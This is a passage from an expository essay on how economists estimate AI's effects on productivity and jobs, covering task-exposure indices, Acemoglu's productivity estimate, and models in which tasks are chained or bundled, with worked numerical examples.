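| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 120 | about 117 |

The last column treats the redesign as if the company had bought a machine for 20 units. If interest and wear on such a machine cost 15 percent a year, 3 of the 120 units in the fourth year go toward that cost. In the official figures, productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by a third, which looks roughly like a J on a graph. Actual productivity was flat for three years and then rose by 17 percent.

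In this example the official figures catch up once the company stops redesigning, but American companies as a whole never stopped. In the 2018 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that productivity was 11.3 percent higher than the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017, mostly because of investments connected with software. The gap grew by about 0.3 percentage points a year, which would account for only part of the slowdown in productivity growth in those years. Nobody records what companies spend on reorganizing, so the economists inferred it from the stock market value of companies that had invested in research, software and hardware. If investors overvalued those companies, the estimate of that spending is too high.

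## Task lists become a forecasting method, 2003 to 2024

By the late 1990s economists knew that companies with more computers employed more educated workers, but they disagreed about why. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) divided work into tasks and asked which ones a computer could do. They used this approach to explain the past, and other researchers later used it to forecast.

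### Routine tasks

Autor and colleagues called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. Monitoring the temperature on a steel finishing line was routine, but driving through city traffic was not, because nobody could write down all the rules drivers follow. As computers became cheaper, the economists expected employers to use them for routine tasks and to want more people for work such as solving problems and managing staff.

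The ratings came from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the US Department of Labor first published in 1939 to help employment offices place job seekers. The department's examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. None of these measured routine work directly, so the economists used two as substitutes: finger dexterity, and how much a job required workers to meet set limits, tolerances or standards. They chose three more scales for other kinds of work.

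They then calculated how much of the work in each of 140 industries had been routine in 1960, and compared this with the industry's use of computers in 1997. In industries where the routine share had been 10 percentage points higher, the share of workers using computers was about 13 percentage points higher. But the routine share explained only a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries.

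The economists mentioned in a footnote that companies were also reorganizing and that this reinforced the changes they had measured. They also warned against assuming that a machine must do everything a worker did. For example, cash machines took over many of bank tellers' functions without verifying signatures or making polite conversation.

### How O*NET describes a job

The Department of Labor replaced the dictionary with O*NET in the late 1990s. Labor market analysts supplied the first ratings, and the department has since updated them by surveying workers and experts in each occupation. It updates only some occupations each year, so parts of the database are always several years old.

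O*NET lists the tasks in each occupation and also rates all occupations on a common set of characteristics. Coelli and Borland (2019) count 246 of these in *Behind the headline number*. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level, packing oranges into crates as quickly as possible is a medium one, and open-heart surgery is a high one. Researchers have to decide which scales matter for their question. David Autor, who had done this for the 2003 study, later admitted to being "at best only moderately comfortable" with such freedom.

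The department did not design O*NET to measure automation or anything like it. Researchers had earlier used its common scales to rank occupations by how easily companies could move them abroad. Their ranking put lawyers and judges near the top and rated telephone operators and data entry clerks as almost impossible to move.

### 47 percent of jobs

The best-known forecast to use O*NET is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning specialist Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. They argued that computers were no longer limited to routine tasks. Cars could already drive themselves, for example.

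Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to choose the 70 occupations they felt most confident about and read O*NET's description of each. They labeled an occupation 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. Thirty-seven of the 70 received a 1. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model to relate the labels to nine O*NET ratings, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, which represented abilities that machines still lacked. They used the model to estimate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations.

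Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7, and counted everyone who worked in one. An occupation with 100,000 workers and a probability of 0.72 added 100,000 people to the total, while one with a probability of 0.68 added none. The total was 47 percent of American employment. They thought these jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", but did not estimate how many would be. Their figure and others like it led to hearings in Congress.

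To check the program, they gave it half of the labels and had it predict the rest. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The labels were therefore consistent with the ratings, but they could still have been wrong. Coelli and Borland question the label for accountants and auditors. The group considered this occupation fully automatable, although its listed tasks include interviewing staff and advising on record systems. The American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* notes that the program's results sometimes contradicted the labels, including those for restaurant servers and law clerks.

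Assuming that everyone in an occupation does the same work affected the estimate more than any of the labels did. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise using a survey of what individual workers did. They estimated that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk, because many people in supposedly automatable occupations also did things that machines could not, such as dealing with customers.

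Frey and Osborne considered some kinds of reorganization. Builders could make parts of a house in a factory, where conditions vary less than on a building site, and let robots do more of the work. Kiva Systems had put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could find their way. The group allowed for such simplification when it labeled the 70 occupations. But it asked only whether a change would help a machine do an existing job, and would not have counted new jobs or products that resulted.

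### Displacement and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo included new tasks in a model they developed in several papers from 2018. In the model, automation displaces workers from the tasks that machines take over. It also makes production cheaper, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do. Meanwhile, companies create new tasks, and people do many of these at first.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used national accounts, rather than ratings of tasks, to find industries where workers' share of income had changed by more than wages and equipment prices could explain. They counted an unexplained fall as displacement and an unexplained rise as the effect of new tasks. In a 2019 article they estimated that displacement had reduced demand for labor by about 0.5 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks had offset nearly all of the reduction. For 1987 to 2017, they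 estimated that displacement had reduced demand by about 0.7 percent a year and that new tasks had offset only half. This method let them measure the effect of new tasks without identifying them, but only after that effect had appeared in the income data.

### Rating tasks for language models

In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, applied the task method to large language models. Human annotators and the company's GPT-4 rated the more than 19,000 tasks in O*NET, mainly on whether a language model, sometimes with additional software, could halve the time a task took. The human annotators knew OpenAI's models well but had not worked in most of the occupations.

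"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80 percent of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of 19 percent. It did not predict when this would happen or how many jobs would be lost. A second set of ratings estimated how much of each task an AI could complete on its own, in five categories from none to all.

### Acemoglu's 0.66 percent

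Acemoglu used the second set of ratings in 2024 to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor and capital, over ten years. The calculation applies the cost-share rule to the whole economy and needs four numbers:

- Exposed tasks accounted for about 20 percent of GDP.
- Businesses would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those tasks.
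- AI would save 27 percent of the labor cost of each task, the average of a 14 percent gain in customer service and a 40 percent gain in writing.
- Labor made up 53.5 percent of the cost of the tasks.

The first two numbers give the share of the economy affected, and the last two give the saving on it:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

An economy that produced $1,000 of goods would produce $1,006.60 after ten years with the same labor and capital, a gain of 0.66 percent. In an April 2024 draft, Acemoglu had put the gain at 0.71 percent, then lowered it to less than 0.55 percent to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn because success depends on context and is difficult to measure. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that 0.71 percent over ten years was only 0.07 percent a year, and thought a much larger effect plausible.

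The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other three as they were:

| Input | Acemoglu's value | Higher value | Result | Result if the input were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed | 20% | 40% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Labor saving per task | 27% | 40% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Labor's share of cost | 53.5% | 65% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

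Doubling any input doubles the result, so the inputs that could be most wrong matter most. The saving per task is probably not one of them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, which would put the result between 0.37 and 0.74 percent. Gains in controlled experiments were larger, at 20 to 60 percent, but more than 70 percent of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks.

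The share of tasks worth automating is the input to Acemoglu's estimate with the weakest evidence. The 23 percent figure comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who calculated when a company would save money by building a system for visual inspection. A company can start using a language model for the price of a subscription, so the share could be much higher for office work. If the share were 100 percent, Acemoglu's estimate would more than quadruple.

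The share of GDP exposed depends partly on how economists read the ratings. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, Arnon (2025) used the same formula and ratings but put this share at 40 percent. Most of the difference comes from the middle category, where AI could do between 50 and 90 percent of each task. Eloundou and colleagues gave this category a score of 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half of each task, and left the category out because he was counting only tasks that AI could do more than half of. Arnon counted the tasks in this category at 70 percent, the middle of the range.

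Arnon estimates that AI will raise productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Unlike Acemoglu, he includes an adoption schedule, based on earlier technologies that 40 to 50 percent of workers were using ten years after they reached the mass market. He also assumes that savings on labor will grow from 25 to 40 percent as AI improves. On this schedule, he estimates that AI added only 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025 and that its contribution will peak at about 0.2 points a year in the early 2030s.

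Arnon could find the source of the disagreement because Acemoglu had stated every assumption, and this transparency is the method's main strength. By contrast, when Rose Sullivan warned in 1940 that telephone service would be completely mechanized within a few years, she gave Congress no inputs that anyone could check or replace.

But correcting the inputs does not add what the formula leaves out. Even if half of the exposed tasks were worth automating, 40 percent of GDP were exposed and AI saved 40 percent of the labor, productivity would rise by only 4.3 percent. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the estimate is presented as covering AI's effect on the whole economy but excludes the most important ways AI could affect it. Acemoglu's figure excludes new tasks and faster scientific progress. Arnon's excludes both of these and changes in product quality, and he lists all three as limitations.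 The ratings are from 2023, and models have since become much more capable.

### Forecasts and later employment

Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's probabilities against changes in American employment between 2013 and 2018. Since employment depends on much more than technology, they asked only whether the probabilities helped predict which occupations would grow or shrink relative to others. Once they had sorted occupations into routine and nonroutine, and manual and cognitive, categories that Frey and Osborne had considered out of date, the probabilities did not improve the predictions. However, five years is a short test of a forecast for ten or twenty, and the technologies Frey and Osborne had in mind were still new.

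In 2022 Michael Handel, a sociologist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, studied occupations that well-known writers had named as likely to lose jobs to robots and AI. He found little sign that these occupations were losing jobs faster than before the recent advances. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, a summary of the study, reports that employment rose in many of the 11 occupations between 2008 and 2018. Some forecasters had also misread job titles. They counted three million drivers as threatened by self-driving trucks, but only 1.7 million of them drove heavy trucks or tractor-trailers, and some of those delivered cement rather than driving long highway routes.

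Exposure scores for language models have done better at identifying which work would change. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) cites a study that found a correlation of more than 0.7 between the scores from Eloundou and colleagues and how people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Using the same scores, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers. In August 2026 they estimated the gap at 19 percent.

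Other evidence is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for writing and translation on online freelancing sites fell by 20 to 50 percent, but that AI's effects in Denmark were smaller than 1 percent. Arnon found that employment in American jobs that AI could do entirely was 0.75 percent lower in 2024 than in 2021, and these jobs made up only about 1 percent of the total. Where exposed occupations did lose young workers, the scores could not have predicted it, because they rate each occupation as a whole and give a 23-year-old programmer the same score as a 50-year-old one. Schaal suggests that experienced workers are harder to replace because they know things that nobody has written down.

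### How far the indices agree

Schaal reports a correlation of only 0.31 between two exposure indices from before ChatGPT, which means one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Michael Webb compared the wording of job tasks with that of patents, while Edward Felten and colleagues used progress on AI benchmarks. If exposure scores measured a stable property of jobs, the two methods should have produced more similar rankings.

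Newer indices agree more. Schaal had a language model rate O*NET's tasks on qualities such as how much training data exists for them, and the results correlated at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. Ratings by different reasoning models correlated with one another at above 0.8. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but the models may make the same mistakes, since they were given the same task descriptions and trained on similar text.

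The newer indices hardly agree with the older ones. Frey and Osborne found the highest risk in low-paid jobs and considered most managers, engineers and scientists safe. Schaal found the highest exposure in those same three groups, and the indices that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared also converge on high-paid work. Part of the reversal is justified, because language models can do things that the software of 2013 could not. But anyone who chose a career in 2013 to avoid the occupations Frey and Osborne rated as risky might well have entered one that the newer indices rate as highly exposed.

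### Work that was not on the list

Over longer periods, people start doing work that no earlier list contained. In 2024 David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles. They estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Some of these titles may describe specialties within older work, so the share of workers doing new work may be lower. Still, a forecaster who correctly rated every task in 1940 would have had no ratings for much of what people did later.

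Work also changes within occupations whose titles stay the same. Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated that shifts in tasks explained 60 percent of the rise in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998, and that changes within occupations accounted for almost half of that effect. In *Within occupation changes dominate changes in what workers do*, Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) found that these changes altered what workers do more than the movement of workers between occupations did. In the 2022 study of threatened occupations, Handel gives the example of legal staff who spend less time reviewing documents once software can do it, and take on other tasks instead of losing their jobs.

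Defenders of the method reply that forecasters can add a term for new tasks, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do in their model, but its size is hard to choose. Suppose a forecaster expects automation to reduce demand for labor by 0.7 percent a year. Demand falls by about 0.35 percent a year if new tasks offset half of this, as they did after 1987, but hardly falls if they offset nearly all of it, as they did before then.

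Patents may help predict where new work will appear. Nurski describes research that separates inventions that add to what workers produce from those that replace what workers do. A patented method for strengthening and repairing fingernails gives nail technicians another service to sell, while a patented wash-and-wear coat takes work away from dry cleaners.

Another reply is that researchers can update the lists. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu and colleagues had a language model with web search describe the tasks in each census occupation for every decade from 1850 to 2010. They compared these descriptions with the text of patents from the same period. Occupations whose tasks were more exposed on average later lost employment relative to others. Among occupations with the same average exposure, those with the exposure concentrated in a few tasks did better, which fits the example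 of the economists' expense reports.

This is the best evidence that task lists can predict which occupations will shrink, as long as the lists are current. The pattern did not hold between 1880 and 1920, when factories were also adopting electric motors. Liu and colleagues attribute the exception to changes in how people defined occupations that were not reflected in the census categories. The language model's descriptions of work in 1900 may also draw on later knowledge. The results compare occupations and do not predict the total number of jobs.

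Liu and colleagues used their findings to forecast that AI will shift demand toward occupations with lower pay, less education and more men, which would partly reverse the twentieth-century trend. The forecast assumes that AI will mainly take over cognitive tasks that require little experience.

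## Models in which tasks depend on each other, 2021 to 2026

Exposure scores add up a job's tasks on the assumption that a machine can take over one without changing the cost or value of the others. Feigenbaum and Gross dropped this assumption for telephone switching, which affected nearly everything else a telephone company did. Other economists have since built models of AI that also drop it. In some of these models, AI displaces fewer people than one would expect from the scores, and in others it takes over work that would be left to people if each task were compared separately.

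### Recommendations and stock

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, model a firm that makes two decisions. Their example is a retailer that chooses what to recommend to customers and what to stock. Without AI, the person who makes recommendations doesn't know what each customer wants, so recommends the most popular product to everyone. The stock manager can rely on this and always has that product ready.

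When AI predicts what each customer wants, the recommendations improve but also vary, so the stock manager no longer knows what to order. This matters less if the firm is modular, meaning that one decision can earn money even if the other goes wrong. Amazon's store is fairly modular, because a customer may buy a second-best product that is available immediately. Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes for its customers and mails them, earns nothing from having the right stock if the customer sends the clothes back.

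Suppose the most popular product suits 60 percent of customers. In a modular shop, a suitable recommendation is worth $10 and having the recommended product in stock is worth $5, independently of each other. In a non-modular shop, the firm earns $20 if both decisions are right and nothing otherwise. Average earnings per customer are then:

| | No AI | AI for recommendations only | AI, and the stock manager knows what it recommends |
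|---|---|---|---|
| Modular shop | $11 | $13 | $15 |
| Non-modular shop | $12 | $12 | $20 |

The modular shop gains from AI immediately, while the non-modular shop gains nothing until its two managers communicate, and then it gains the most. In their 2022 book *Power and Prediction*, the same three economists use "point solution" for AI that a firm can adopt without changing anything else, and "system solution" for AI that requires changes elsewhere.

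A trial of AI in the non-modular shop's recommendations would show no benefit, so a forecaster who relied on it would expect too little. Assuming that the stock would always match would lead the forecaster to predict the full $8 too early. The economist Timothy Bresnahan argued in 2020 that AI would spread mainly among firms that were already modular. The model of Agrawal and colleagues supports this only for firms that don't improve their internal communication.

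### When the quality of tasks multiplies

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which one badly done task lowers the value of all the others, much as one mistake in a recipe can spoil a dish. The economist Michael Kremer used the term "O-ring" for this kind of production in 1993, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the model. Output is the quality of each task multiplied together:

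output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The quality of a task that a person does is a × (hours spent on it), where a is the worker's skill. A machine does a task at a fixed quality, θ. If machines take over k of the n tasks, the worker divides the same h hours among those that remain:

output = θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose that before automation, a worker divides six hours equally among three tasks. Each hour adds one unit of quality, so each task reaches a quality of 2, which is also the machine's quality.

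| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 |
| 3 | none | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |

Automating one task more than doubles output because the worker has an extra hour for each of the other two. Output would rise as long as the machine's quality was above 8/9, which is less than half the quality the worker had achieved on that task.

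The firm could send the worker home after four hours and still produce 8 units. But the last two hours now add 10 units, more than the whole day used to produce, so the firm has a strong reason to keep the worker and may even pay them more. The job would get an exposure score of one-third, which many readers would take to mean that the firm needs a third less labor. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement in such jobs.

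The worker becomes more valuable with each task that is automated, until the last one is. Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* finds the same reversal for the whole economy. Demand for human work rises while machines can do only some steps of a complex task, and falls once they can do them all. Rising wages in a partly automated job are therefore poor evidence that the job is safe.

Scoring tasks one at a time can also lead a forecaster to predict too little automation. Suppose the machine's quality rises to 3, each unit of output sells for $1, and renting the machine costs $20 a day per task. Automating one task raises output from 8 to 27, which adds $19 in revenue, less than the $20 rent. Automating two raises output from 8 to 54, which adds $46 in revenue for $40 in rent. The firm would therefore automate the two tasks together but wouldn't automate just one.

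These large gains depend on the assumption that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality. If quality rose only with the square root of time, automating the first task at the worker's old quality would raise output by 50 percent instead of 125. For work such as entering orders into a database, more time would probably add very little once the entries were correct, so the firm might prefer to cut hours.

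Employment also depends on how much more customers buy, as with the medical laboratory's tests, and on how many tasks a job has. If automating a task costs $10 million, the firm still pays the worker's wage when 19 other tasks remain, but saves it when that task is the only one left. For this reason Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants have higher exposure scores. The argument is strongest for long-distance drivers who do little besides driving, and Handel found far fewer of them than some forecasters had assumed.

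### Exposure in a few tasks or in many

Liu and colleagues found in historical data that occupations did better when their exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested whether this also held for AI between 2010 and 2023. They searched résumés for employees who had built AI applications for their firms, used a language model to extract what each application did, and compared those uses with O*NET's task descriptions. Their exposure scores therefore reflect what each firm had adopted rather than what AI could do in principle.

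Firms may build AI for jobs they have trouble filling, or adopt it because they are already growing. To separate AI's effects from these causes, the economists compared firms by the universities where they had historically recruited. If State Street hires mainly from Boston University, for example, and that university starts producing more AI specialists, State Street can adopt AI more cheaply for reasons largely unrelated to its own prospects. The method could still mislead if those universities' other graduates were improving at the same time.

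They found that when an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5 percent over five years. When the exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, its share rose by about 7.5 percent. An occupation that made up 10 percent of a firm's staff would fall to about 8.6 percent with the higher exposure, but only to about 9.3 percent if that exposure was also more concentrated.

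Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people. Within firms, highly exposed, well-paid occupations lost about 3.1 percent of employment relative to the least exposed. Ranking occupations by exposure alone would have mispredicted how two groups fared across the economy. The highly exposed, well-paid occupations gained slightly because they were more common in growing firms. Food preparation workers had almost no exposure but lost share because their employers seldom adopted AI and grew more slowly.

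The data omit firms that bought AI from outside suppliers, and most of the data predate language models. A language model can help with many tasks in the same job, so exposure may now be less concentrated than it was with the specialized software of the 2010s. If so, workers would have fewer unaffected tasks to move to.

### Weak and strong bundles

Workers can move their time to the remaining tasks only if those tasks stay in their job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one of them or do it alone while a person does the other.

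In a weak bundle, the firm can separate the tasks cheaply. AI takes over one of them, the job becomes narrower, and the firm needs fewer people unless lower prices bring in many more customers. Exposure scores should then at least indicate the correct direction of the change in employment. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks would cost too much, so a person still does the job and AI improves their performance.

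The telephone operator's job seems to have been a weak bundle, since the companies managed to give operators' other duties to other workers. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* describes the jobs of nurses and store managers as still mostly safe from such splitting, because they combine thinking with physical and social work. These classifications are judgments, and O*NET's lists don't include the cost of separating one task from another. Before automatic switching, a list of an operator's many duties could easily have made the job look like a strong bundle.

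### Chains of steps

Tasks also affect each other through their order. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who uses AI to find data, analyze it and draft a report. The data scientist could check each step, or let AI do all three and check only the report. The paper calls a run of AI steps with one check at the end an AI chain.

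If the final result is wrong, AI tries the whole chain again. The expected time a person spends on it is therefore:

time = minutes per check ÷ the probability that AI gets every step right

If AI succeeds half the time, for example, the person checks twice on average.

Suppose a check takes 4 minutes, and AI succeeds at three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. A person would take 6 minutes for the first step, 5 for the second and 6 for the third. On the middle step, AI would need 4/0.6 = 6.7 minutes of a person's time, so the person is better at it. A forecaster who compared the steps one at a time would leave it to the person and give the others to AI:

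4/0.9 + 5 + 4/0.9 = 13.9 minutes

If AI does all three steps as a chain, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.486, and the total is:

4/0.486 = 8.2 minutes

Without AI, the three steps take 17 minutes. The firm should automate all three, even though a person does the middle step better, because leaving that step to a person would mean checking AI's work twice, once before the step and once after. The forecaster would predict a saving of 18 percent, but automating the whole chain saves 52 percent.

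In an example from Demirer and colleagues, AI fails at the middle step of a chain 70 percent of the time, but the chain still takes 15.6 units of time instead of 35.4. Most of this saving comes from the previous step, which would take a person 25 units and which AI nearly always gets right.

The calculation assumes that a person can judge the whole chain from its last result as quickly as a single step. This is doubtful when a report is based on the wrong data, because it may still look good. If checking the chain in the first example took 7 minutes, the total would be 7/0.486 = 14.4 minutes, and the person should keep the middle step. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains may take longer to check, but say chaining is still worthwhile if the extra time is small enough.

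Small improvements in AI can have no effect for a while and then change the work suddenly. In the first example, the person keeps the middle step as long as AI's chance of success there is below about 0.36, so an improvement from 0.20 to 0.35 changes nothing. Just above 0.36, AI takes over the step. The person, who used to check, do the middle step and check again, now does only one kind of check. The saving is tiny at that point but grows with every further improvement. Demirer and colleagues compare this pattern to the productivity J-curve, but their calculations show no initial dip because they leave out what the firm spends on changing its process.

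How much time a chain saves also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a job has two 8-minute steps that AI does fairly well, with a 0.7 chance of success and a 6-minute check, and two 6-minute steps that it does badly. Even the better steps would each take 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes with AI, so AI isn't worth using for any single step. If the two kinds of step alternate, the person does all four without AI in 28 minutes. If the two better steps are consecutive, a chain does both in 6/0.49 = 12.2 minutes and the total falls to 24.2, a saving of 13 percent. The task list and the exposure score are the same in both cases.

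Lecturing and tutoring differ in a similar way. A lecturer researches a topic, finds examples and drafts slides before class, so AI could do much of the preparation in one run. A tutor does the same kinds of work in short pieces between a student's questions. In Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Peyman Shahidi, one of the economists who developed the model, says the scope for automating a tutor's work is very limited.

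### Evidence for chains

Demirer and colleagues tested these ideas with two sets of data. One contains the tasks of more than 850 occupations in O*NET. They combined human ratings of exposure with Anthropic's records of which tasks people used Claude for. O*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in the most plausible order.

The other set covers 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and inventory, from a catalogue by APQC, a research organization. People who do this work recorded the order of the steps. But the catalogue has no information on AI, so the economists gave each step the ratings of the O*NET task with the most similar description. Many steps had no good match, so only 4 percent of them count as done with AI, compared with 13 percent of O*NET tasks.

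| Prediction | O*NET tasks, ordered by a language model | Business processes, ordered by practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| AI does steps in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orders | Average run of 1.16 steps, longer than in random orders |
| AI is more likely to do a step if it does the one next to it | 11 percentage points more likely; 4 to 6 after comparing similar occupations or tasks | Too few similar steps to test |
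| AI does less where exposed steps are scattered | No clear effect | 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less for each standard deviation of scattering |

The economists measured how scattered the exposed steps are, which they call fragmentation. They counted each run of exposed steps as one task and every other step as its own task, then divided the number of tasks by the number of steps. If two neighboring steps in a five-step process are exposed, the process could become four tasks, for an index of 4/5, or 0.8. If the two exposed steps are apart, the index stays at 1. They compared processes with the same share of exposed steps, so the result reflects how the steps are arranged.

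The effect on neighboring tasks is large for a technology that people used for only 13 percent of tasks. It disappeared for tasks two places away once the economists compared similar occupations or tasks, as expected if most chains are short. They reached the same conclusions with ten different prompts, and their method recovered much of the known order in the business processes and in eight logs of real work.

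The language model could still have produced some of the clustering by placing similar tasks next to each other. AI tends to perform about equally well on similar tasks, so they would form runs even if nobody chained them. The business processes don't rely on the invented order but may have the same problem, since neighboring steps often have similar descriptions and could match the same O*NET task.

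Anthropic's records also show which tasks people brought to Claude, but not whether Claude did several in a row with only one check. The economists describe their results as associations. The fragmentation results are better evidence than the results for runs that the arrangement of tasks matters, because they compare processes with equal exposure. However, they cover only routine business operations.

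### Errors in both directions

In all these examples the boundaries between jobs stay fixed, but over a longer period firms can also redraw them. In a second model by Demirer and colleagues, a worker's hourly pay covers every skill the job requires, even during simple tasks. For example, a university pays a professor's full rate for wiping the board, because bringing in someone else during the lecture would take more time than it saved.

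AI can make jobs narrower or broader in this model. Suppose a job has two one-hour tasks, one requiring a skill worth $30 an hour and the other a skill worth $20. One person with both skills costs $50 an hour, or $100 in total. Two specialists cost $50 for the tasks, plus the time the first spends explaining the work to the second. If that takes two hours, it adds $60 and brings the total to $110, so the firm keeps one job. Now suppose AI does the first task, and checking it takes an hour but requires a skill worth only $10. One person now costs $60, while two cost $50, including $20 for the explaining, so the firm splits the job.

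If explaining the work had taken only an hour and a half, the firm would have used two specialists from the start, for $95. Suppose AI then halves the time for the first task without changing the skill it needs. Having one person do both tasks now costs $75 and using two people costs $80, so the firm combines the jobs. An exposure score would count both changes as AI helping with one of two tasks.

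*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) offers a way to predict whether automation will split a job or widen it. A job tends to split if the machine has standard connections to the rest of the work, and can widen if running the machine requires knowledge of the particular case. Even AI that automates nothing can change jobs by making it easier to pick up where a colleague left off. Gans also finds that a strong bundle of tasks can protect a senior job while eliminating the junior job whose holder used to do the automated task. This could help explain why young workers have lost ground in exposed occupations, although the studies that found that pattern did not test this explanation.

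Researchers who estimate AI's effect on wages usually assume that jobs keep their old boundaries. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist after AI starts reading images. The hospital could combine advising doctors with supervising the AI in one broad job, or give the supervision to a specialist. AI takes over the same task in both cases, but the skills that earn the most would differ. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans showed that the error from assuming fixed boundaries has "no unconditional sign" and can make a positive effect look negative or the reverse.

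The models also disagree about whether work changes suddenly. Chains and O-ring jobs can change all at once when AI reaches a threshold. Gans finds that the boundaries between jobs change gradually as long as the number of jobs stays the same and machines lack standard connections. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) link tasks through data, so automating one can produce information that helps automate others. Even if machines eventually do everything in their model, the last tasks take a long time to automate. The share of work that people do falls as a power of time, so it might go from 20 percent after ten years to 10 percent after twenty and 5 percent after forty.

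Sudden changes in firms can add up to gradual change in an economy, because some firms use AI more successfully than others and firms would reach their thresholds at different times. Demirer and colleagues show that, under fairly strict assumptions, many firms that each need every step done can together look like an economy that smoothly substitutes one kind of labor for another. Forecasters may therefore not need to predict each firm's jump when they study a whole economy, but they would for a handful of firms, where one reorganization could change the total.

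Forecasters who rely on exposure scores will tend to overestimate job losses where AI takes over a few tasks in a strong bundle, and underestimate them where AI is close to taking over the last task. They will also overestimate how much work people keep where the steps AI does best are next to each other, and underestimate it where those steps are scattered. Correcting these errors requires information that O*NET doesn't collect, such as the order of the steps and the cost of handing work over. Gans suggests that researchers record how workers divide their time before and after adopting AI, whether they do the remaining tasks better, and which new specialist jobs employers advertise.

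## How firms have reorganized around AI, 2017 to 2026

If tasks depend on each other, two firms with the same AI can get very different results from it. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, tested this with 515 fast-growing startups. Every startup received technical training, access to leading AI models and credits to pay for them. The researchers showed a randomly chosen group case studies of companies that had reorganized their workflows, teams and business models around AI. The others attended workshops on general business practices for startups.

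| Measure | Startups that saw the case studies, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Likelihood of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 90% higher |
| Demand for outside capital | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labor | No change |

Exposure scores could not have predicted these differences, because random selection made the two groups' work similar on average. Most of the additional uses were in product development and strategy. In *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes a field services startup that replaced the work of its dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and collections staff with a sequence of AI modules. Another startup automated the classification, compliance checks and pricing of bids without hiring technical staff, and went from no revenue to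 $40,000 during the ten-week program.

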